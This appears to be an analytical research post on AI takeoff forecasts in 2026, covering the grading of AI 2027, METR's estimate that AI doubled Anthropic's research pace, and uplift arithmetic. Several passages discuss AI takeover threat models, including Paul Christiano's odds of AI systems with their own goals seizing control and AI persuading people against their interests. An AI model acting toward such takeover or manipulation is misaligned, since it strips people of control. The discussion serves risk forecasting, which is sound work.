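All of this evidence concerns the world outside AI companies, but a takeoff could advance far inside those companies before it depended on anyone else. Cotra told Narayanan in their 2025 conversation that she worried companies would use AI almost entirely to build better AI, putting just enough effort into products to keep investors interested. Everyone else would then feel the effects late and suddenly.

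An AI company avoids most of the delays in the four stages. It builds tools for its own researchers, who are keen to use them. A failed experiment usually wastes only some computing time, and no regulator has to approve a new way of organising the research team. The company needs money and chips from outside, but investors can supply the money long before hospitals or courts have changed how they work. METR's estimate that Anthropic doubled its pace is consistent with this.

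Cotra also pointed out that the most cautious users determine when AI takes over the last job, but anyone can cause the first explosive consequences. People who want to use AI for harm, for example, won't wait for a regulator.

Narayanan answered that effects on the rest of the world would be gradual whatever happened inside the companies. He thought the companies would have to learn much of what they needed from real customers, and that they had already put more work into products than they had wanted to. If he is right about the learning, AI research itself would depend on adoption, which would answer much of Cotra's argument. Her argument would also be weaker if companies kept needing people to judge which research is worth doing, though two rejected papers are thin evidence for that. Narayanan said it would count against his view if an AI learned a real-world skill mostly in the lab,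 such as planning a wedding or drafting a good legal complaint after talking to the client.

If companies can automate their research without outside help, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to show that even a vastly superhuman AI couldn't do much without everyone else's cooperation. Their case would then depend on their doubts about superintelligence. They argue that few tasks are like chess, where computation alone gives a decisive advantage. They predict, for instance, that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If the prediction about persuasion is wrong, AI could have large effects through people who never decided to adopt it, and slow drug approvals wouldn't prevent this. Otherwise, slow adoption would mostly hide a fast takeoff until late, as it would by Cotra's measure.

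Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine outsiders looking inside the companies and seeing AI systems quickly rise to the level of team leaders, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money. He said this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views.

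## How progress in 2026 compared with the forecasts

In autumn 2026, METR got inside access to Anthropic and estimated that the company had doubled its pace. This estimate persuaded several well-known forecasters that AI was moving faster than they had expected, but their expectations had differed a lot. In August 2025, Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought AI would probably need a fairly large, trend-breaking breakthrough to fully automate AI research before 2028. Progress in 2026 was very fast compared with that forecast, but for most of the year it was rather slow compared with *AI 2027*, published in April 2025.

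*AI 2027* described faster progress than its authors' median forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project, and his co-authors' medians were later. Progress at three quarters of the scenario's pace could therefore still be faster than most of its authors expected.

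The date of a forecast matters too. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025, but two months later, after trying newer ones, had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Many people were surprised by progress that followed an existing trend. Since September 2024, the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising two to three times faster than before, and it kept rising at that rate through the pessimism of late 2025.

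### Grading *AI 2027*

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what had happened and scored the pace of progress on each measure, with 100% meaning on schedule and 50% meaning half as fast. The overall pace was about 65%, and a preliminary analysis in July raised it to about 75%.

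| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation for a leading company | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| AI's contribution to software research | Rising during 2025 | Reached the scenario's starting level by the end of 2025 |

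These measures can move independently. A company can find more customers for a model without improving its benchmark scores, and investors can change their minds about a company whose models haven't changed. The overall figure also depends on how the forecasters average the results. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though the forecasters considered this a worse method.

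The 80% time horizon for coding was ahead of or behind the forecast depending on which version was used for comparison. It had moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecasters' 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error.

The forecast for AI's contribution to research, or uplift, scored badly for another reason. It started from too high an estimate. One of the forecasters at the AI Futures Project explained that the team had written the scenario before METR published a study in which AI slowed programmers down. The team later lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025. For example, if a forecast puts uplift at 1.3 in early 2025 and 1.6 a year later, but it actually rises from 1.0 to 1.3, uplift has grown as much as predicted but is still a year behind the forecast.

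*AI 2027* places the whole takeoff in 2027. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in chips and staff to slow, so they moved the estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### The April and August forecasts

These are the median dates that the two men gave for the Automated Coder during 2026:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
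|---|---|---|
| January | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explained the April change partly by new data. Progress looked faster on a new version of METR's time-horizon tests, and recent models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Coding agents had also become much more popular. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

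The rest came from Kokotajlo's judgement about what an Automated Coder must be able to do. He had assumed it would need to complete three-year tasks with 80% reliability, but Opus 4.6 impressed him enough to lower this to one year. Nobody can measure the required task length, yet lowering it has a large effect, removing about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate.

In August, Lifland and colleagues said their forecasts had changed little. Kokotajlo's median had moved by more than half a year, but that is small compared with the uncertainty. Lifland's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. They also said the new dates assumed AI would advance as fast as technically feasible. Their earlier forecasts had been vague about this, so the dates in the table aren't strictly comparable.

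The forecasters now had three ways to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive: time horizons, revenue and coding uplift. Uplift is how many times faster coders work with AI, and the uplift method assumes that the gain above 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo thought AI was making coders twice as fast, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On those estimates, the gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which would take 21 months and put the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

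The starting figure was very uncertain. Lifland and colleagues cited a METR study with estimates of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought were too low, and a survey of Anthropic staff whose answers averaged 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, a starting figure of 1.2 gives a date of spring 2029, and 4 gives September 2027. Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that the three methods gave him similar dates, but he had guessed the inputs to all of them. The forecasters tried not to look at the results before choosing their inputs, but admitted that they might still have been biased towards their existing views.

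The August grading estimated that actual progress was 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario, depending on the measures included. The forecast for public interest in AI was the furthest off, at least on the survey chosen to track it. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

### The jump with Claude Mythos Preview

Five days after the April forecasts, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It scored about 8 points higher on the company's capabilities index than Opus 4.6, which was two months older. At the earlier rate of just under 16 points a year, that gain would have taken six months.

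According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic estimated that the index was rising 1.86 times as fast as before if the new trend began with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6. The title comes from the larger figure, which rests on two models. The essay also calculates that if the time horizon doubled every month from then on, by the end of 2026 AI would complete tasks that take a person five years. Its author did not expect this and thought the jump was probably an outlier.

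Anthropic credited Mythos's gains to human researchers. After interviewing them, it concluded that earlier models had not helped much, but it kept the details secret. Wiblin thought Mythos's size alone might explain the jump, since it was rumoured to be about five times as large as the Opus models. Training a much bigger model produces a large gain once, and then progress returns to its usual rate until the next such model.

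The next releases fitted this explanation. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend. An improved Mythos came out two months later, and progress between the two versions had been no faster than before, although Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos in their research. In early July Wiblin concluded that a permanently faster rate had not begun, but he warned that two data points were not enough to be sure.

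By contrast, METR estimated in November that progress on the capabilities index since October 2025 had been roughly twice as fast as before, according to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That period includes the Mythos jump, when the index rose 8 points in two months instead of the 2.6 expected from the earlier trend of 15.5 points a year. Doubling that trend adds 15.5 points over a year, and the jump accounts for more than 5 of them. If Anthropic got the jump from a one-time increase in model size, about a third of the year's extra progress may have had little to do with AI doing research.

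### November: behind and ahead at once

After METR's report, all the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The new forecasts also imply a short takeoff, because TED-AI follows SAR within a few months in many of the futures the forecasters consider likely.

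Lifland and colleagues judged that AI was accelerating research 1.7-fold in autumn 2026, five months earlier than *AI 2027* had forecast. The August grade could also be right, because it covers how far a mixture of benchmarks, revenue, valuations and other measures had moved since early 2025, while the five-month lead concerns only the acceleration of research.

The reversal is still strange, because AI's contribution to research had been one of the measures furthest behind the forecasts in both February and August. Either it grew extremely fast in the autumn, the earlier estimates were too low, or METR's estimate is too high.

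The forecasters' own models had made such a result look very unlikely. Even Kokotajlo's, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. This is partly because his August coding uplift of 2 would reach only about 2.5 by November at his growth rate. By Cotra's square-root rule, an overall factor of 1.7 requires an uplift of roughly four to six across all research work.

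Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in the model but reached no strong conclusion. When a reasonable model gave a measured result a 4% chance, the measurement may also be wrong. METR itself would not have been surprised if the true acceleration from all causes was as low as 1.3.

Their new forecasts didn't come only from this model:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
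| Staff reports of uplift keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's research tasks keep moving to higher levels of automation | Late 2027 |
| Each point on the capabilities index keeps adding more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, using only runs that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

Only the last method allows for automation to speed up progress further. The others still mostly give 2027, so a forecast of SAR in that year doesn't depend on an explosion having begun. But the methods share much of their evidence, relying heavily on METR's estimate and on what Anthropic reports about its own staff and tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence for the forecast than it seems.

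### Christiano's estimates

Paul Christiano's warnings stood out because he had argued for a gradual takeoff for so long. He now heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, although he gave his estimates as a private citizen. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, published an interview with his one-year figures, and EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reported the longer-term one:

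- **Superintelligence within a year:** about one in three on the current path, if developers do not slow down. He means AI that is much better than people at almost everything and that they would have very little chance of controlling. Patel describes it as powerful enough to overthrow the government.
- **An AI takeover within a year:** closer to 10% than to 1%. If developers go full speed ahead, without precautions that would slow them significantly, the risk is significantly higher than 10%.
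- **An AI takeover within three years:** near 50%, if AI companies take no proactive steps.

Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano, in a Toronto lecture, defined a takeover as AI systems with their own goals being in charge, as humans are today. Anyone who tried to stop them, he said, would do as badly as one person fighting the American military.

The one-third figure is conditional on nobody slowing down, while the 10% figure includes the possibility that they do, so it would be a mistake to divide 10% by one third and conclude that superintelligence has a 30% chance of taking over.

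He already gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance in 2021, so his views have changed less than it may seem. The biggest change is in how soon he thinks it could come. Much of what happened in 2026 also fits his earlier view that AI would help somewhat with AI research well before it could take over that research. Nobody has reported finding the kind of missing piece that Yudkowsky had in mind.

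His economic predictions would do much worse if superintelligence arrived within a year. In 2023 he expected AI to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth became explosive. In July 2026, Wiblin reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were on course for combined annualized revenue of just over $200 billion by the end of the year, about a hundredth of $20 trillion. World output would not have doubled over four years either, so if it then doubled within a single year, the takeoff would count as fast by the test he proposed in 2018. Although he is a leading advocate of gradual takeoff, he now gives a substantial chance to a scenario that would probably count as fast by his own measures.

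Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, attributes his change of view to METR's finding and to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. METR's report cannot be the whole explanation, because two months before it came out, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quoted him warning of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". But by November he was relying partly on the same evidence as the AI Futures Project, so his estimates do not independently confirm theirs.

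According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Patel, who in 2025 stressed how little language models learn on the job, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

### The pioneers' warning

At the end of September, a broader group had warned that AI might soon compress years of progress into months or less (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). The group included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The chief scientist of OpenAI and the chief scientific officer of Microsoft also signed (Olson, 2026, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*).

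Chan and colleagues estimate that a year's worth of progress at today's pace could eventually take about five weeks. The estimate depends on *r*, which must exceed 1 for fully automated research to accelerate. They cite values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

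Those are large assumptions, and the paper acknowledges that the data on *r* are limited and that computing power might run short. The AI Futures Project's comparable ratio was about 0.8, which would give no such acceleration. Davidson co-wrote the paper, so it partly restates a case he had already made.

The paper is more cautious about dates than the November forecasts. Chan and colleagues expected AI to automate most AI research within a few years and thought full automation in that time was possible. Under some tentative extrapolations, AI would complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. Chan and colleagues said that AI's productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but were probably getting close.

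They want governments to require standard reports on how far companies have automated their research, to develop ways of steering and constraining an intelligence explosion, and to prepare for its effects. Employees of AI companies have some interest in making their products sound powerful, but that alone would be an odd reason to ask for mandatory reporting.

### One redacted report

Most of the November updates rely heavily on METR's report. Lifland and colleagues called it the biggest single influence on their new forecasts, and Davidson's update was conditional on taking it at face value. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the estimate. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted version.

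Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks some people are now overreacting. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though if there is no slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He objects to treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of one possibility, and wants plans that would work whether or not it comes that soon.

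He also thinks the updates came late. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster pace for months, and he asks why anyone needed to hear it from three people at METR before believing it. The updates could have been both late and too large, since people who ignore evidence for months can easily overreact to one report.

But forecasters had reasons to discount what the companies told them. Anthropic's April survey, which found a fourfold uplift, was an informal poll of 130 employees, and Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would take an uplift about ten times larger. Greenblatt calculated that if the fourfold uplift were real, it would speed up overall progress by about 1.75 times, almost exactly what Lifland and colleagues inferred in November. But he didn't believe the survey, and estimated the uplift at 1.7 times.

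## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

METR's November estimate changed many forecasts because METR had seen data that outsiders normally don't see. Its public report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), leaves out much of that data. The remaining evidence makes a fairly strong case that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

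### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also saw Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and its forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

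METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks (those with a clear goal and a checkable answer) about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, which is a broader claim than METR made.

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |
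| Anthropic's capabilities index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

At 1.9 times the old rate, the index gained almost two years' worth of earlier progress in one year.

METR offers two possible reasons why the figure drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the Anthropic-only figure could be more accurate. People outside Anthropic can't easily tell which explanation is right.

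Mowshowitz thinks the newer, unreleased internal models rule out the view that Claude Mythos Preview was a single step up and that the pace has otherwise not changed, though he grants that someone who looks only at public models can argue this. Including the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in the documentation for an earlier Claude release, to 1.9.

### How much of it is due to AI

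METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues inferred. If the pace is really only 1.3 times the old rate, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.24 times.

Measuring a faster pace of AI progress doesn't identify its cause. Epoch AI tested four measures of AI capability for acceleration and found strong evidence of it in three, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models were a new method that did not require AI to do any research. METR's baseline period already includes their arrival, so they can't easily explain a further doubling, although companies kept expanding the reinforcement learning behind them.

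METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the faster pace in late 2025 and that AI became the main cause later. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". So the speed-up came mostly from AI working with people, and AI was not yet doing all the research itself, as it would in the feedback loop that forecasters worry about.

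### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers speed up. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. For example, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't see how it reached that conclusion.

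METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and say when they depended on redacted evidence. That evidence does not settle the matter either. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure how to read it.

The process had other problems. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Because nobody else can repeat the analysis, readers have to treat the estimate as the opinion of well-informed experts, though none of these problems shows that it is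 wrong.

### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer at the company merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code, up from a few per cent before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Claude Code succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks that staff gave it, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier, though another copy of Claude graded the results.

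Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain. Human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, as it did at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

In September, Anthropic added a measure of the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads". Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that this share had risen from under 1% to 26%. If that 26% stopped taking up any human time and the rest went no faster, research as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Most of a larger speed-up would have to come from AI helping with the work that people still lead.

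OpenAI's data on how its researchers use agents suggest a more limited role for AI. Naam cited the data in September when he argued that AI was automating only short pieces of the research process. Automating many short pieces can save a lot of time, but people still have to connect them, and that work may not go any faster.

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code by October, but the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

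At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, seemed to contradict this in an interview, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Both statements could be true, because a company can release models more often without their capabilities rising faster over the year. AI can also contribute a lot to a steady pace if research has become harder, since progress would have slowed without it. Still, when a company's AI writes most of its code but its index hasn't accelerated, that is good evidence that the amount of AI-written code is a poor measure of research speed.

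### From eight times the code to research speed

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, worked out what Anthropic's eightfold figure would imply if all the extra code were as useful as the old code. He presents the result as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI does nothing for the other half of their work. In the simplest version of his model, research output is

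output = code^½ × other work^½

The exponent for each kind of work is the share of time it took before AI. If coding took half of a researcher's time, eight times as much code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8.

This version assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between coding and other work. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend heavily on an elasticity of this kind, but Kwa's estimate hardly does:

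| Elasticity | Coding speed-up per hour | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (neutral) | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is of little use without the other work, researchers who can code faster will spend less time coding. For their code output to rise eightfold, coding must then have become extremely fast, which frees most of their day for the other work. If code can replace the other work, they will code nearly all day, so a much smaller speed-up is enough to raise their output eightfold. By mathematical coincidence, these effects almost cancel out when code output rises about eightfold.

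Kwa also tried a version in which AI helps less with high-stakes code, such as the code for a large experiment, than with routine scripts. This lowered the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7.

To get from researchers to the company's progress, he used a formula that Greenblatt gave in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. In this formula, the speed of software progress is proportional to

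labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

With no extra computing power, an uplift of 2.8 makes software progress 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8 times, as fast.

Kwa compares this 1.8 with Anthropic's threshold of a doubling in overall progress, but the 1.8 covers only algorithmic progress. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the other third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. He therefore calculates an overall acceleration of about 1.5 (2/3 × 1.8 + 1/3).

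| Researcher uplift | Software progress | Overall acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 (Kwa's estimate from code) | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff poll) | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 (Cotra's estimate for autumn 2026) | 3.5 | 2.7 |

These are the speeds at the moment the uplift arrives, before faster progress has used up the easier ideas.

### From a doubled pace back to the researchers

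Cotra worked in the opposite direction, starting from METR's doubling and inferring an initial uplift of four to nine times. Greenblatt's formula requires an uplift of 5.3, in the middle of her range. Her square-root rule is equivalent to using an exponent of 0.5 instead of 0.55, so the choice of formula explains little of the difference between Kwa's 2.8 and her estimate of about ten for today.

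Some of the difference comes from timing, since Kwa's figure is for April to June and hers is for the autumn. Code output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the spring. By Kwa's rule, uplift rose from about 1.6 to 2.8 over those two quarters. If it rose by the same proportion again, it would reach about 5 by the end of 2026.

Kwa also leaves out any help with work other than coding, whereas Cotra's uplift covers everything a researcher does. If AI made the other half of the work 1.3 times as productive, his estimate would rise to 3.2. To reach the fourfold figure from the staff poll, AI would have to double the output of that half. To reach tenfold with eight times the code, AI would have to increase that half's output more than twelvefold, which is hard to believe for meetings, reading and deciding what to do next.

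The remaining difference is that Cotra allows for research getting harder. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that research effort normally has to triple every year to keep software improving at its usual pace. On that estimate, effort has to grow ninefold a year for software to improve twice as fast. After five months, effort must be about 1.6 times what it would have been at the usual pace, which by the square-root rule takes 2.5 times as much labour. An uplift that began at four therefore has to reach ten by then.

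If software improves three times as fast, the uplift over the same five months is more than fiftyfold instead of ninefold. Cotra's tenfold figure therefore fits the lower end of her range much better than the upper end. With two thirds of progress coming from software, doubling its pace makes overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, which happens to match Lifland and colleagues' estimate of AI's contribution.

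Cotra notes that her tenfold estimate agrees well with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say internal models now give them about a twelvefold uplift. The agreement is somewhat encouraging, but both figures are very rough. Greenblatt considers labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible. Doubling the overall pace at the start would take a 3.7-fold uplift with an exponent of 0.7, or a 21-fold uplift with an exponent of 0.3.

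In April, Anthropic gave an even higher estimate of the uplift needed to double the pace, about forty. If that were right, an uplift of twelve could not have doubled it. Either Anthropic's arithmetic was wrong, which Greenblatt suspected at the time, or AI has contributed less than METR thinks.

### More chips for experiments

Both calculations assume that the computing power available for experiments keeps growing at its usual rate. Tadepalli (2026) doubts this in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. If AI made researchers several times as productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more computing power to test their ideas. He estimates that accounting for this extra computing power reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%.

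In Greenblatt's formula, if labour and experiment compute both rise 2.5-fold above trend, software progress also becomes 2.5 times as fast. Overall progress then doubles with an uplift of 2.5 instead of 5.3. Kwa's estimate from the code is higher than 2.5, so the gap between him and Cotra could disappear without anyone being badly wrong about how much AI speeds up researchers.

METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster, but that doesn't necessarily answer this, because a company can use more of its chips for experiments without making its training runs larger. Still, an incentive to add computing power is not evidence that Anthropic did so. Buying chips takes time, and the company also needs them to serve customers. A check on how Anthropic divided computing power between capabilities and safety might have helped a little, but the company cancelled it.

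If Anthropic moved chips to research because AI had made research more productive, then AI in one sense caused the acceleration, even though much of it came from the extra chips. Tadepalli's way of counting is more useful for thinking about takeoff. A software-only explosion would have to happen with a fixed stock of chips, so a speed-up that depended on extra chips is weaker evidence that one is possible.

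### Code that adds little

Kwa's calculation depends on the new code being as valuable as the old, and he lists several reasons why it may not be.

Code written with AI may take more lines to do the same task. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, ten open-source developers completed some tasks with AI and others without it. Their code was 1.22 to 2.57 times as long when they could use AI. Adjusting for this with a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and Kwa's uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1. Greenblatt's full formula then gives an overall acceleration of about 1.3.

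Kwa thinks longer code can explain only part of the rise. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level. Code from newer models did not seem much wordier to him, so most of the later increase to eight times the old level must have another cause.

Some of the code may also be of little value. People at METR now generate web interfaces and diagrams of their projects that they would never have written by hand. In a more useful case at Anthropic, Claude made over 800 fixes in April that reduced a class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic would not have spent that much of an engineer's time on it. So although the speed-up was very large, the work was probably worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's best work, and little of it may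 have helped research.

In Demirer and colleagues' study, GitHub developers made 2.4 times as many commits once they used agents, but released only 1.3 times as much software. If the value of Anthropic's research rose as weakly with code as releases did with commits, eight times as much code would mean an uplift of about 1.9. Demirer and colleagues' elasticity of 0.25 is also hard to fit into Kwa's model, because researchers would have to be writing code more than 250 times as fast for their output to have risen eightfold. More likely, some of them are producing code because it has become easy and enjoyable, a possibility Kwa also raises.

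He still considers an uplift below 2 unlikely, because that would require these effects to be very large and AI to be of little help with anything but code. His central estimate of about 2.5 seems reasonable for spring 2026, and it would put the overall acceleration at around 1.4, well short of a doubling.

### What people report about their own speed

In a 2025 trial, METR randomly assigned developers' tasks to be done with or without AI and compared how long they took. AI made the developers about 20% slower, although they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

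This is a good reason to distrust the fourfold uplift in Anthropic's staff poll. Anthropic also thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) similarly doubted an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

People may also have answered different questions. Greenblatt distinguishes between working four times as fast at everything, having four times as many colleagues, and doing this week's tasks in a quarter of the time they would take by hand. Only the first is a fourfold researcher uplift in the sense used here. The third can overstate uplift because this week's tasks may include many that people took on only because AI made them easy.

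Still, the error found in the 2025 trial is too small to account for a fourfold gain. The developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, which would reduce a fourfold uplift to 2.7 and a twelvefold one to 8. The models in the trial were also much weaker, and Kwa attributes part of the slowdown to developers' inexperience with AI. Nobody knows whether the error has grown or shrunk since then.

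METR later found it difficult to repeat the trial because developers liked using AI too much to take part in a proper experiment without it. Those it surveyed reported an average uplift of around 2.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gets around this by comparing one model with another. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

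This avoids self-reports, and because everyone had the same task, nobody could inflate the result by taking on easy extra work. If Opus 4.6 already made people 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast on this task. But METR didn't measure the gain from Opus 4.6, and a pilot with a single task can't represent research as a whole. Making a script run faster is also close to the best case for AI. In Anthropic's own test of a similar skill, the speed-up Claude models achieved over the starting code rose about seventeenfold, from 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, and nobody thinks research sped up by that much.

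### Benchmarks and the share offering

The public evidence for METR's doubling rests mainly on the capabilities index, which has weaknesses. A company can raise its scores by tuning its models for particular tests without making them more useful. This would make the index rise faster only if such tuning had increased, since adding the same number of points to every model wouldn't change the rate.

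The earlier trend was about 15.5 points a year, so a 1.9-fold acceleration means about 29 points a year. If five of those points came from extra tuning of the newest models, however, the acceleration would be about 1.6-fold. METR also warns that Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on more and more of its benchmarks, which leaves fewer tests that can distinguish the newest models.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to look fast. METR's report came out two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. Investors pay more for a company that seems to be pulling ahead of its rivals. Outsiders depend on Anthropic for the code figures, the staff polls and the data that METR analysed.

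But Anthropic has sometimes published the less impressive number. Its public risk report in August said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below twofold and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Anthropic had reasons to understate the speed-up as well as to overstate it, because a larger number would have brought the company closer to a threshold in its own safety policy. Google DeepMind's parent company also has investors to impress, but the lab reported no significant speed-up.

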